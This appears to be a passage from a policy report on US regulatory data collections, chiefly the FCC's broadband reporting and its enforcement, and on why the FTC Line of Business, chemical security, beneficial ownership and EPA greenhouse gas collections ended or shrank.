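The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and satellite companies, has required internet providers to report on their networks since 2000. Unlike the Census Bureau, which must keep companies' answers secret, the FCC now publishes most of what providers report, address by address, and anyone who spots a mistake can challenge it. For about twenty years before it began doing so, the FCC relied on a form that made coverage look much better than it was.

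### Form 477 and the census block

On Form 477, providers report how many broadband connections they have in service. They also used to report the census blocks where service was available. A census block is the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes counts, and it may be a single city block or many square miles of ranchland. If a provider could serve one location in a block, the FCC counted the whole block as served.

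Suppose a rural block has 50 homes, and only the one beside the highway can get cable. The cable company truthfully lists the block, and the official figures count all 50 homes as able to get broadband. An official looking for places to subsidize would pass over the other 49. An auditor who checked the company's report against the instructions would find nothing wrong.

Ferry County, Washington, had a similar problem on a larger scale. FCC data showed 100 percent broadband access, while Microsoft put coverage at 2 percent, according to *FCC proposes a $164,000 fine against ISP*, a Speed Matters article from the Communications Workers of America union. The figures may measure different things, since a household can have broadband available without buying it, but that seems unlikely to explain a 98-point gap.

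False reports made the figures less accurate. In 2020 the FCC accused a provider called Barrier of claiming "vastly" more subscribers in parts of Suffolk County, New York, than there were housing units. Barrier had also allegedly failed to file Form 477 data for over a decade and given investigators inaccurate answers, according to Next TV's *FCC Proposes Maximum Fine for Bad Broadband Data*. The FCC proposed a fine of about $164,000.

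One company's false report could distort the national totals, because a block counted as served if even one provider claimed to serve it. Suppose a company falsely claimed 1,000 blocks of 50 homes each, and other providers really did cover 900 of them. The count of homes without broadband wouldn't change in those 900 blocks. In the other 100, it would miss 5,000 homes, and no other provider's report would contradict the claim. False reports therefore did the most harm in places with no broadband, which the government most wanted to find.

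An automated check can catch a company that reports more subscribers than there are houses. A more plausible false claim was hard to disprove, even for people who lived in the census block. A resident could show that the company didn't serve her own house, but the company's claim to cover the block was true if it could serve even one location there.

### What Congress ordered in 2020

Congress passed the Broadband Deployment Accuracy and Technological Availability Act, or Broadband DATA Act, in March 2020. Much of the act wrote into law a plan the FCC had adopted the previous August, according to the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order and Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The FCC kept Form 477 for counting subscriptions and created the Broadband Data Collection for reports on where people can get service.

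Providers of home internet now report individual locations twice a year, by March 1 with data as of the end of December and by September 1 with data as of the end of June. A provider may list a location only if it already serves it or could connect it within 10 business days of a request, without charges or delays for extending its network. A fiber company can't list a farmhouse that it could reach only by digging a trench next spring. In the block of 50 homes, the cable company would list one home.

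All providers work from the same list of about 116 million locations, which the FCC calls the Fabric. Without it, one company might report a farm by its mailbox and another by its barn, and nobody could be sure they meant the same place. The FCC publishes the providers' claims on its National Broadband Map. Mobile companies submit coverage areas instead of locations because their customers move around.

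Congress also requires the FCC to audit the reports and to let residents, companies, tribes, and state and local governments challenge both the claims of service and the Fabric. Congress made it unlawful to "willfully and knowingly, or recklessly" submit materially inaccurate or incomplete data about where broadband is available or how good it is. The FCC put the same ban in its rules, at 47 CFR 1.7009, and defined a material error as one with a substantial impact on its collection and use of the data.

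The word "recklessly" means the FCC doesn't have to prove that a company knew its claims were false. A corporate officer has to certify that the report is true to the best of the officer's knowledge, and an engineer has to certify the data too. The engineer originally had to be a licensed professional engineer. In June 2025 the FCC began accepting other qualified engineers, after providers complained that licensed ones were costly and hard to find.

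The FCC treats rules it writes under the act as exempt from the Paperwork Reduction Act, so it didn't need OMB clearance for them. Even so, providers didn't send in their first reports under the act until the second half of 2022, more than two years after Congress passed it.

### A challenge to one address in Ohio

In August 2022 Jefferson County Cable TV, a small company in Toronto, Ohio, reported that it could serve 8,178 addresses, including one in Bergholz, about 20 miles away. An individual challenged the Bergholz claim on November 30, according to *Jefferson County Cable TV Inc* (2024), the FCC settlement that ended the case.

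Once the FCC accepts a challenge like this, the provider has 60 days to concede or dispute it. If the provider disputes it, it must try to settle the matter with the challenger and report the result within another 60 days. FCC staff decide the case only if the two sides still disagree, and a 2021 infrastructure law gives the staff 90 days to do so. The process can take about seven months. A provider that doesn't report the result loses automatically, and some have lost this way because they found the two steps confusing.

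In Bergholz, the company told the resident in writing that it had claimed the address "so that they would not allocate broadband expansion money" where it had already invested, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Imposes $10,000 Fine on ISP for False Broadband Claims*. Ryan Grewell, the founder of a competing provider, had heard about the problem from his own customers, StateScoop reported.

The FCC's Enforcement Bureau sent the company a letter of inquiry on March 1, 2023. The company's next report, filed that month, listed 6,605 addresses. Both reports included the Bergholz address and nearly 1,500 others like it that the company could not connect within 10 business days. These addresses made up roughly 18 percent of the first report and 23 percent of the second. The company removed them all on May 19, 170 days after the challenge.

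The company admitted that it hadn't taken the time to understand the FCC's instructions. In March 2024 it agreed to pay $10,000, appoint a compliance officer, train its staff every year and report to the FCC three times over two years.

A complaint about one house in Bergholz led to about 1,500 corrections because investigators looked at the rest of the company's report. In an ordinary challenge, the company could have conceded that address and left its other false claims on the map.

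States often challenge many addresses at once. In early 2023 Wisconsin's utility regulator challenged 1,141 locations that Frontier, a much larger provider, claimed to serve. Frontier conceded 72 and disputed 1,066. Near the end of the period for settling the dispute, Frontier told the FCC that the state now agreed with it about all 1,066, which would have kept the FCC from deciding the challenges. The state had not agreed. It told Frontier that it would defer to the FCC's review, and the FCC then decided the challenges. In December 2024 Frontier agreed to pay nearly $288,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Frontier Agrees to Pay $288,000 Over Broadband Data Violations* (2024).

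### Fines and the cost of filing

Fines for not filing predate the new system. In March 2015 the FCC proposed $20,000 in penalties against Rio Verde Wireless over a late Form 477 and unanswered questions, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Issues Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture for Rio Verde Wireless* (2015). The form arrived five weeks late. The FCC's base fine for failing to file a required form was then $3,000, according to *Bureau Settles Rio Verde Wireless Notice of Apparent Liability*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye.

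Under the new system, the FCC uses a base fine of $15,000 for each missed filing. In September 2024 it sent notices to nine providers. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Cracks Down on ISPs For Not Filing Broadband Data* (2024) described these as apparently the first of their kind, which seems right only for the new system, given the Rio Verde case. One of the nine, National Telecom of Michigan, had missed three filings in two years despite several reminders, but the FCC counted only the two from the previous 12 months. According to Wireless Estimator's *FCC to ISPs*, eight of the companies faced fines of about $30,000 each and the ninth faced $15,000, which comes to about $255,000 in all. The FCC has also issued citations to 11 companies for not filing, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

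| Company | Alleged or admitted violation | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Verde Wireless, 2015 | Late Form 477 and unanswered questions | $20,000 | Proposed, later settled |
| Barrier, 2020 | False and missing Form 477 data, inaccurate answers | About $164,000 | Proposed |
| Jefferson County Cable, March 2024 | About 1,500 false locations in each of two reports | $10,000 | Agreed |
| Eight providers, September 2024 | Two missed filings each | About $30,000 each | Proposed |
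| Mobile Communications, September 2024 | One missed filing | $15,000 | Proposed |
| Frontier, December 2024 | False statement during a challenge | Nearly $288,000 | Agreed |

For most small providers, filing is probably cheaper than paying the $15,000 fine. At $100 an hour for staff and engineers, a report would have to take more than 150 hours to cost more than the fine. A company with a few thousand addresses is unlikely to need that long once its network records are in order. Paying the fine also doesn't excuse a company from filing the next report.

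The penalty for false claims looks weaker. Jefferson County Cable paid a fine of about $7 for each false location, and it had made the claims to keep a subsidized competitor away. At $60 a month per customer, losing 14 customers for a year would have cost the company more than the fine. The compliance plan added to its costs, but probably not enough to change that comparison much.

The amounts also give a careless provider the wrong incentive. A company that sent nothing for two rounds faced a proposed fine of $30,000, while one that twice sent in about 1,500 false addresses settled for $10,000. Settlements tend to be lower than proposed fines, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a manager short of time could still reasonably conclude that a sloppy report is safer than none.

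### What the public can see

The FCC has to publish each provider's availability data, and providers can't ask it to keep those data confidential. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential business information, is therefore of little use to providers.

Other parts of the reports stay private. A provider can ask the FCC to withhold its subscriber counts. The FCC also presumes several technical details are confidential, including the coordinates of wireless base stations and the network data a company hands over when the FCC checks its claims. A competitor can see where a company says it offers service, but not how many customers it has there or where its equipment is.

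Dozens of providers disputed this division by asking the FCC to keep secret their methods for deciding which locations they could serve. Next TV checked more than two dozen of the requests for its article *FCC Denies Broadband Data-Confidentiality Requests* and found that the FCC had refused them all. Most of the companies had used nearly identical wording, calling the information "highly sensitive."

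The FCC gave two reasons for refusing. The public needed to know the methods to check the results, and the companies hadn't explained how disclosure would put them at a disadvantage when their rivals had to disclose the same thing. The second reason is persuasive for a method of mapping coverage, since every provider needs one and none earns money from it. It would be less persuasive for information that is worth more to one company than to another, such as where each plans to build next.

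Publishing locations can sometimes reveal customers too. When a provider stops selling an old service but keeps it running for existing subscribers, every address on its list for that service belongs to one of them. The FCC lets providers ask for confidential treatment of these addresses. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, would rather providers not report them at all. The Pew Charitable Trusts objected to keeping them confidential, because the service exists and the map is supposed to show what is available.

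### What the FCC changed in 2026

The FCC revised the collection in May 2026, partly under a deregulation program called "Delete, Delete, Delete." The clearest change is to audits. Previously, a provider that failed an audit had 30 days to correct its own report. Under the new rule, FCC staff notify the provider and then remove the location from the map themselves, or lower the advertised speed if the provider can't deliver it.

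NTCA, an association of rural providers, had warned that companies have less reason to report accurately if the only consequence of overstating coverage is removal from the map. This is true, but it was also true when companies had to make the correction themselves. The new rule mostly saves time, and the FCC can still fine a company for the original error.

The FCC also stopped requiring notice to providers when someone challenges an entry in the Fabric, for instance because a barn is listed as a house. Providers used to have a right to respond before the FCC settled these challenges. In practice, the FCC had notified providers only by posting a file online each month, and it will keep posting that file.

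FCC staff counted how often a second party had challenged a location after the first challenge, to show that providers rarely disagreed with the results. This happened with 11,759 of about 2.67 million existing locations (roughly 0.4 percent) and 6,402 of about 645,000 newly added ones (roughly 1 percent). These low rates suggest that most of the challenges were uncontroversial, but some providers may not have noticed them because they had to search a monthly download to find them.

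Other changes reduced or limited what companies must report. Form 477 used to count any connection faster than 200 kilobits per second in at least one direction, including lines that businesses buy on customized terms. It now uses the newer collection's definition of broadband, which excludes those lines.

The FCC also decided not to ask satellite companies for more evidence. They report service at over 99.7 percent of locations in the country, although a mountain or trees can block the signal at a particular house and a satellite system can serve only a limited number of customers in one area. The FCC had considered requiring data on each system's capacity with every report. Rural providers' groups supported the idea, while SpaceX and Amazon, which both have satellite businesses, opposed it.

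The FCC concluded that the burden outweighed the benefit because satellite companies already submit similar data when they apply for licenses. However, it acknowledged in a footnote that the license forms cover what a company may operate, while the additional data would have covered what it was actually operating. Checking whether a household can get service today requires data on actual operations, which the FCC can still request when it investigates a particular company.

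In the same document, the FCC asked for comment on several proposals. It may stop collecting data on home internet slower than 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. It may also stop collecting data on 3G mobile service, which only 10 of 52 mobile providers still reported in June 2025. About 74,000 square kilometers, mostly in Alaska, have 3G and nothing better, so the FCC asked whether to make an exception there. It may also combine the two 60-day periods for challenges by individual residents into one.

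A more contentious proposal would make it easier for providers to restore locations to the map after losing a challenge or failing an audit. Providers currently have to submit network data showing that they can now serve those locations. CTIA suggested restoring locations automatically if they make up less than 2 percent of the provider's locations in a state. A provider that reports 500,000 locations in a state could then restore nearly 10,000 without new evidence, and some residents who had successfully challenged a claim would have to challenge it again.

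Wireless companies have a better argument, which is that an accurate report can be out of date almost immediately. T-Mobile pointed out that its ability to serve another home depends on how much capacity is left on the local network. Since 2023, a provider has been able to concede a challenge while maintaining that its claim was correct on the reporting date. The FCC asked whether such a provider should need less evidence to restore the location later.

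### Whether the reports became more accurate

Reporting by individual location instead of by block removed an error built into Form 477. Even if providers were no more careful than before, the cable company in the earlier example would now claim one home instead of 50.

The list of locations also seems to have stabilized. It has stayed at about 116 million entries through five revisions and grew by only 0.04 percent between June and December 2025. The FCC added roughly 645,000 locations after challenges, which suggests that outsiders knew about many buildings the original list had missed.

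These figures measure how well the FCC knows where the buildings are, but not whether providers can serve them. Jefferson County Cable got about a fifth of its addresses wrong, but the FCC investigated it after a complaint, so other companies may do much better. Results from ordinary challenges have a similar bias, because people mostly challenge claims that look wrong. Frontier conceded only about 6 percent of the locations Wisconsin challenged, but how much a company concedes isn't a good measure of accuracy either. A published audit of randomly chosen locations would give a better estimate of the error rate.

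FCC staff have also had trouble checking some of the answers they require. Cable and fiber companies must report a maximum buffer, the farthest distance from certain network equipment at which they assume they can connect a customer. After eight rounds of filings, the FCC wrote that this question had caused substantial confusion and that its staff couldn't verify the answers without more data about each network. It has proposed asking for the distance only when it is already examining a company's network.

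Checking mobile coverage is also slow. A company under review can submit either network data or on-the-ground speed tests. Staff use the network data to model where a signal should reach, but they often have to ask the company follow-up questions, which can add weeks. Speed tests usually cause fewer data problems, although testers have to find a road into the right area and their phones sometimes fail.

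### Why outsiders check the map

Much of the checking comes from people who could lose money if the map is wrong. Congress requires the FCC to use the map when it awards new funding to build broadband networks, and other agencies use it too. Louisiana alone received $1.355 billion from BEAD, the main federal program for extending broadband. If a provider falsely claims to serve a farmhouse, the family there may miss out on a subsidized connection, a competing provider may lose the chance to build it, and the state may get less money for its program.

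Those people can benefit from reading a company's report closely, which FCC staff could never do for 116 million locations. The resident in Bergholz and the Wisconsin regulator both challenged claims that the FCC had accepted. Grewell, the competing provider, learned what he needed from his customers, without any inside information.

The same money gives providers a reason to exaggerate, as Jefferson County Cable did. Challenges are therefore most useful where a false claim could block a subsidy. In a city where three companies already offer fast service, hardly anyone benefits from proving that a fourth does not, so errors there may stay on the map for years. Outsiders also have less reason to look for service a provider failed to report, although the omission could lead an agency to pay for a second network where one already exists.

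The checks also depend on outsiders being able to test a claim easily. A resident can call the company and ask for a connection, and a phone owner can run the FCC's speed test app. Outsiders would find a report on AI chips much harder to check, because they can't count the machines inside a data center. They would also have less reason to try, unless the government tied money or some other benefit to the reported numbers.

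## Collections that were ended or cut back, 1974 to 2026

Census business surveys, Commerce's defense surveys, energy forms and broadband reports are all still running. We can't tell from these alone whether secrecy rules or fines kept them going, because collections with similar rules and fines have ended. Between 1974 and 2026, one of four other large collections stopped after four years of data, another expired, a third lost more than 99.9 percent of its respondents, and the government has proposed ending most of the fourth.

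### The FTC's Line of Business reports

In the 1960s many large manufacturers bought companies in unrelated industries. A firm that made both tires and chemicals published one set of accounts, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it earned on tires. The FTC wanted this information because unusually high profits across an industry can be a sign of weak competition.

In August 1975, after a smaller survey for 1973, the FTC ordered 450 of the largest manufacturers to report their revenues, costs, profits and assets for 1974. They had to divide these figures among 260 manufacturing categories, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978). The FTC planned to add up the figures in each category and use the totals to choose industries to investigate.

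Companies had to divide shared costs among their businesses, and the method they chose could change the profit they reported for each one. Suppose the tire and chemical firm spent $50 million on its head office, and tires brought in 60 percent of its sales but employed 80 percent of its workers. Chemicals would bear $20 million of the cost if the firm split it by sales, but only $10 million if it split it by workers, which would raise the reported profit on chemicals by $10 million. Companies argued that totals built from such choices would mean little, and that the FTC's categories didn't match real markets. The FTC replied that its staff could correct for accounting differences statistically and that many of the differences would cancel out.

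The FTC drew its authority from section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require annual or special reports on a company's business, conduct and management. The section has no termination date and doesn't mention product lines. The penalty for delay was the same $100 a day that St. Regis had faced, or $36,500 for a year. The FTC estimated that an average response took 960 hours and cost $24,000, according to GAO (1979). Five companies in the litigation put their own costs at between $150,000 and $3 million. By their own figures, those five would have saved money by paying the fine, but the FTC could ask a court to order them to file.

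Under its regulations, the FTC could use the answers only for statistical reports that identified no company. Nine of the companies were defending themselves in FTC antitrust cases at the time and feared that the agency's prosecutors would read their forms anyway.

The FTC refused requests from 180 companies to withdraw its orders, and the dispute went to court. The companies conceded that the FTC had the power to demand reports and mostly attacked its procedure. They argued that it should have issued a formal regulation first, and that GAO, which then cleared independent agencies' forms, should have checked that the data would be meaningful. They also argued that the form was too burdensome and that rivals could work out individual figures from the published totals.

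The D.C. Circuit rejected all of the companies' objections in 1978. It treated an order to report as a step in an investigation, which doesn't require a regulation. It found that GAO had no duty to judge whether the FTC needed the data, and that the companies' fears about publication were premature. It also accepted the trial judge's finding that even the companies' highest cost estimates were trivial next to their operating budgets.

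The same opinion applied the 1962 census amendment. In a companion survey, the FTC had asked more than 1,100 manufacturers for the value of their 1972 shipments, using almost the same question and product categories as the Census Bureau. The companies argued that the amendment protected the figures in their file copies of census reports as well as the copies themselves, but the judges let the FTC ask the question.

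By then the FTC had lost several years. GAO found in April 1979 that about 40 percent of the companies still hadn't supplied data and that the FTC hadn't published any reports. The program had cost the FTC about $1.2 million over five years, while filling in four annual forms could cost the companies more than $37 million. GAO approved the form for another year but told the FTC to plan how it would weigh the benefits against the costs. FTC staff agreed in principle but doubted they could put a number on the benefits.

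The FTC could not easily prove its critics wrong. GAO thought outside experts could best judge the data once the FTC published some reports, but the lawsuits had delayed publication. The confidentiality rules also kept outsiders from examining the forms themselves.

The companies had more success in Congress. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes how industries the FTC had investigated focused on the bill reauthorizing the agency and persuaded Congress to cut its powers in several areas. The resulting 1980 act kept the Line of Business program but gave it a secrecy rule much like that of the census. Only designated sworn employees could read a company's report, the FTC could use it only for statistical purposes, and nobody could give identifiable data to the public or to another federal agency.

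The secrecy rule gave companies most of what they could have wanted on confidentiality, but the FTC still ended the program after collecting data for 1974 through 1977. A history by the American Antitrust Institute (2018) dates the rise and fall of the FTC's systematic financial statistics from 1939 to 1984. It is hard to separate the effects of the cost, the backlash and a new administration that wanted less regulation. The secrecy rule was still in the U.S. Code in June 2026, although companies no longer file the reports it covers.

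Another FTC collection, the Quarterly Financial Report, survived. It collects ordinary income statements and balance sheets from companies, without dividing them by product. In the early 1980s Congress moved it into the census title of the US Code and told the Commerce Department to run it much as the FTC had. The Census Bureau still runs it. Respondents mostly had the figures already, which probably helped it last, but its move to an agency that didn't enforce antitrust law might also explain its survival.

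### Security reports from chemical plants

Congress authorized the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006 to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing up the plants that held them. Businesses that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report their holdings to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later took over the program and used the reports to decide which sites were high-risk. Operators of those sites had to write a security plan, admit inspectors, and submit the names of people with access to the chemicals so they could be checked against terrorist records.

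The government used all of this information for regulation, since each site's answers determined what that site had to do next. The law kept the reports from the public because they would have helped an attacker choose a target. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $25,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation.

Congress had given the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program a termination date and extended it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for another two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The Senate was about to leave for its summer recess, so the bill could pass in time only if no senator objected. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected on July 26, and the program expired that week.

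Paul argued that Congress should first ask whether the program worked and whether it duplicated other federal rules. Both questions were reasonable, because nobody can count any attacks the program prevented, and chemical plants also answer to other agencies on worker safety and accidental releases. But letting the authority expire didn't produce an evaluation, and it ended the useful parts of the program along with any duplicate ones.

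CISA told the roughly 3,300 high-risk sites that the rules no longer bound them and that they didn't have to report their chemicals (*CFATS Expiration Notice*, on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, 2023). CISA could no longer make sites carry out the security plans it had approved, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. It could only offer voluntary help. Kelly Murray, the official in charge of the program, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory program for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

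Before the program lapsed in July 2023, CISA was carrying out about 160 inspections and checking 9,000 names a month, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). Congress still hadn't restored the program two years later. At those rates, CISA would have missed about 3,800 inspections and 216,000 name checks by then. Its list of sites also went out of date, because a warehouse that began storing a dangerous chemical after the lapse didn't have to tell CISA.

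Much of the chemical industry wanted the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to continue. The National Association of Chemical Distributors complained that the program's lapse left companies to face security threats "on their own," according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* (2023).

Chemical makers still report to the Commerce Department under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some substances were on both lists, including the phosphorus trichloride in the earlier example of a Louisiana plant. The industry broadly supported both collections, and both gave officials data they could act on. The main difference is that the treaty reports have no termination date. A senator who wanted to end them would need a majority for repeal, while Paul only had to object to an extension.

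### Beneficial ownership reports

Until recently, a person could set up a company in most states without telling any government who really owned it. The Corporate Transparency Act was meant to change this by requiring most small companies to give the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) the names of the people who own or control them, known as beneficial owners. Congress passed the act as part of a defense bill, which became law on January 1, 2021 after both chambers overrode President Trump's veto, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s CTA Exemption*.

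The statute was far more specific than section 6(b). It defined a beneficial owner, listed the facts to report and exempted 23 kinds of entity, including companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States and over $5 million in revenue. A willful failure to report could bring a penalty of $500 a day, before inflation adjustments, plus a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. FinCEN would keep the reports in a private database for law enforcement, national security officials and a few other authorized users. An official who leaked them could go to prison for five years.

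The reporting requirement exempted large firms, so it fell mainly on small ones, many of which had no lawyer or accountant on staff. FinCEN expected 32.6 million companies to report in the first year. If each had needed only one hour, they would have spent about 75 times as many hours in total as the FTC's 450 manufacturers were supposed to spend on Line of Business forms.

Small businesses and their associations sued over the Corporate Transparency Act. National Small Business United argued that the act exceeded Congress's power over interstate commerce and violated the Fourth Amendment. Existing companies had until January 1, 2025 to file. A district court blocked the act on December 3, 2024, an appeals court revived it on December 23, and another of its panels blocked it again on December 26. Another ruling restored the filing requirement in February 2025, according to Land Line's *BOI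 reporting*. The next month, the Treasury announced that it wouldn't enforce penalties against American companies, and then exempted them through an interim rule.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the change as relief for small businesses from a burdensome rule. The Treasury relied on a clause in the law that lets it exempt "any entity or class of entities." To do so, it must find that the entities' reports wouldn't benefit the public or be highly useful to police and national security officials, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree. The Treasury calls this authority broad, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*.

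The final rule took effect on August 14, 2026. Companies formed under foreign law still have to report if they register to do business in a state or on tribal land and no other exemption applies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. These companies don't have to name their American owners. FinCEN also plans to delete what Americans have already reported (Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026)).

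Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, they argue that Congress never authorized an exemption for every domestic company, that the Treasury didn't justify its change of position, and that deleting the data would violate federal record-keeping rules. They calculate that the rule cut the number of reporting companies from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000.

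The states seem to have the better argument about what Congress intended, because Congress wrote the act mainly to learn who owned American companies. The Treasury's best reply is that the clause doesn't limit the size of a class. But the Treasury must still show that the reports wouldn't be highly useful, which is awkward because it spent years saying they would be.

Meanwhile, the government has been defending the act itself. The Eleventh Circuit upheld it in December 2025, and the small business plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In August 2026 the government urged the Court not to take the case, partly because the plaintiffs no longer had to report. The government acknowledged that a future administration could withdraw the exemptions, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*.

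Deleting the reports would make it harder to restore the requirement. FinCEN expects to finish the deletion by February 2027, so an administration that took office in 2029 would have to collect the reports again from the beginning. Companies that had already filed once, only for the requirement to be dropped, might reasonably wait to see whether the restored one lasted.

### Greenhouse gas reports

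The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected greenhouse gas reports from large industrial sites since 2010. Sites generally have to report if they emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or an equivalent amount of other gases, and so do suppliers whose fuel would produce that much when burned (J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026)). Roughly 8,000 facilities have to report. EPA publishes most of their emissions figures, because the Clean Air Act doesn't let companies keep emissions data confidential. The inflation-adjusted penalty for a violation can exceed $100,000 a day.

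In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories in its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Parts of the remaining category, oil and gas, would stay in the program, but EPA would suspend their reports until 2034. Congress had ordered a charge on excess methane from those operations and later postponed it to 2034, so EPA argued that it didn't need the data sooner.

EPA argues that the program is expensive and achieves little. It said the program "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment," according to ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*, and claimed that repeal would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. However, Congress had asked for information, and emissions reports, like any statistical collection, don't change what they measure by themselves.

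The legal dispute is about how much reporting Congress required. A spending law for fiscal year 2008 told EPA to write a rule requiring reports from all sectors of the economy. EPA wrote it under the Clean Air Act, which lets the agency demand information it needs to carry out that act. EPA now says that the spending law doesn't require it to continue the program, and that most of the data serve no purpose under the Clean Air Act. Opponents can answer that Congress wanted continuing reports and that the Clean Air Act gives EPA broad power to gather information.

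The outcome may depend on other cases, including a court challenge to EPA's argument that it has no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. If judges agree with EPA there and in later cases about power plants and factories, the emissions data will have fewer uses under the act. If they disagree, EPA will find it harder to call the data unnecessary.

EPA hasn't finalized the repeal. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March 31 to October 30 (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for the delay, according to NAM's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. On October 14 EPA moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, this time without first asking for public comment. Reports on 2026 emissions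 are still due three weeks later.

EPA said it needed the second delay because it had more than 50,000 comments to consider and its online reporting system wasn't ready. The agency has also lost nearly a quarter of its workforce since January 2025, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. Two environmental groups sued over the delay on October 22. That month, Administrator Lee Zeldin indicated that EPA hadn't yet decided the scope of a final rule.

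Many companies that file the reports want the reporting to continue. Some told EPA that they use the data to comply with foreign governments' rules and to show customers that American products have relatively low emissions (National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*). Oil and gas companies wanted weaker methane reporting but did not want to lose the federal system, according to *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026). Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, both urged EPA to withdraw the proposal because they were concerned about investment in carbon capture and the competitiveness of energy exports.

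State governments depend on the program too. At least nine state programs refer to the federal rules, and New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities could stop working if EPA repealed the measurement methods they cite. Colorado had relied on EPA's online system. When that system wasn't ready for the 2025 reports, the state made its own forms and kept its October 2 deadline. Companies that hoped for less paperwork could have to file different forms in several states.

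### Why these collections ended or shrank

| Collection | Maximum penalty for not reporting | Who could see a company's answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of Business | $100 a day | Sworn FTC staff, for statistics, after 1980 | The FTC stopped after collecting 1977 data |
| Chemical facilities | $25,000 a day* | Officials, but not the public | Authority expired in July 2023 |
| Beneficial ownership | $500 a day,* a $10,000 fine and two years in prison | Law enforcement and other authorized users | The Treasury exempted American companies |
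| Greenhouse gases | Over $100,000 a day | Anyone, for most emissions data | EPA proposed repeal and postponed reports |

*Before adjustments for inflation.

Heavier penalties and stricter secrecy did not stop officials from ending collections. The two collections with the largest daily fines still ran into trouble, and the FTC's program ended after Congress had given it a secrecy rule modeled on the census. Penalties and secrecy may still improve the answers companies give while a collection is running.

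Only the chemical security program ended because its authority expired. Expiry is the one cause that can end a collection without opponents persuading anyone, and this program lapsed even though nearly the whole House and much of the industry wanted to continue it. Congress also let the Defense Production Act lapse twice but revived it both times, perhaps because the military depends on it.

The executive branch made the changes to ownership and greenhouse gas reporting, and Congress repealed neither statute. The Treasury used an exemption clause to change ownership reporting, and EPA proposed to withdraw its own greenhouse gas regulation. A detailed statute therefore gives a reporting requirement limited protection if it also lets an agency decide who must report. Postponing a deadline can have much of the same effect without a final decision, since nobody outside the companies can use 2025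 emissions data until the companies file them.

Lack of money wasn't the main cause in any of the four cases. The FTC spent only about $240,000 a year on its reports, far less than the companies did. But the loss of staff at EPA may have contributed to the delays there, and companies can't meet a reporting duty if they have nowhere to send the report. Budget cuts may have done more damage at the Energy Information Administration in the 1980s.

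Organized opposition mattered most for the Line of Business and ownership reports. Neither group of opponents won in court in the end, but the manufacturers' lawsuits were the main reason the FTC had published no Line of Business reports by April 1979, about a year before Congress cut the agency's powers. The small businesses' lawsuits suspended the duty to file ownership reports for most of the period from early December 2024 until February 2025, and the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies in March. The oil companies that sued over Form EIA-28 still had to file it. Collections can also be ended or cut back without organized opposition, since many chemical companies and greenhouse gas reporters wanted their programs to continue.

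Whether anyone outside the agency already relied on the data may explain these outcomes better. The FTC had published nothing by 1979, and the ownership database had barely started when the Treasury gave it up, so few people would have noticed the loss of either. Companies, states, investors and others had used the greenhouse gas reports for 15 years, and EPA was still undecided more than a year after proposing repeal. The chemical security program doesn't fit this explanation well. It had run for about as long and had its industry's support, but its data were secret, and its supporters had only a few days to overcome one senator's opposition.

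## Surveys of electricity use by cryptocurrency miners and data centers, 2024 to 2026

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) has twice tried to survey the operators of large computing facilities. In early 2024 it sent bitcoin miners a compulsory form, then withdrew it 33 days after asking permission to use it. In 2026 it turned to data centers, running voluntary pilots and then, in November, proposing a yearly national survey. Both times EIA could rely on the same 1974 statutes, which let it demand information from major energy consumers, and the two attempts differed mainly in how it sought clearance.

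### The mining survey, day by day

Bitcoin miners compete to add transactions to a shared ledger, and they earn new bitcoins when they win. They run warehouses full of specialized computers day and night, which uses a lot of electricity.

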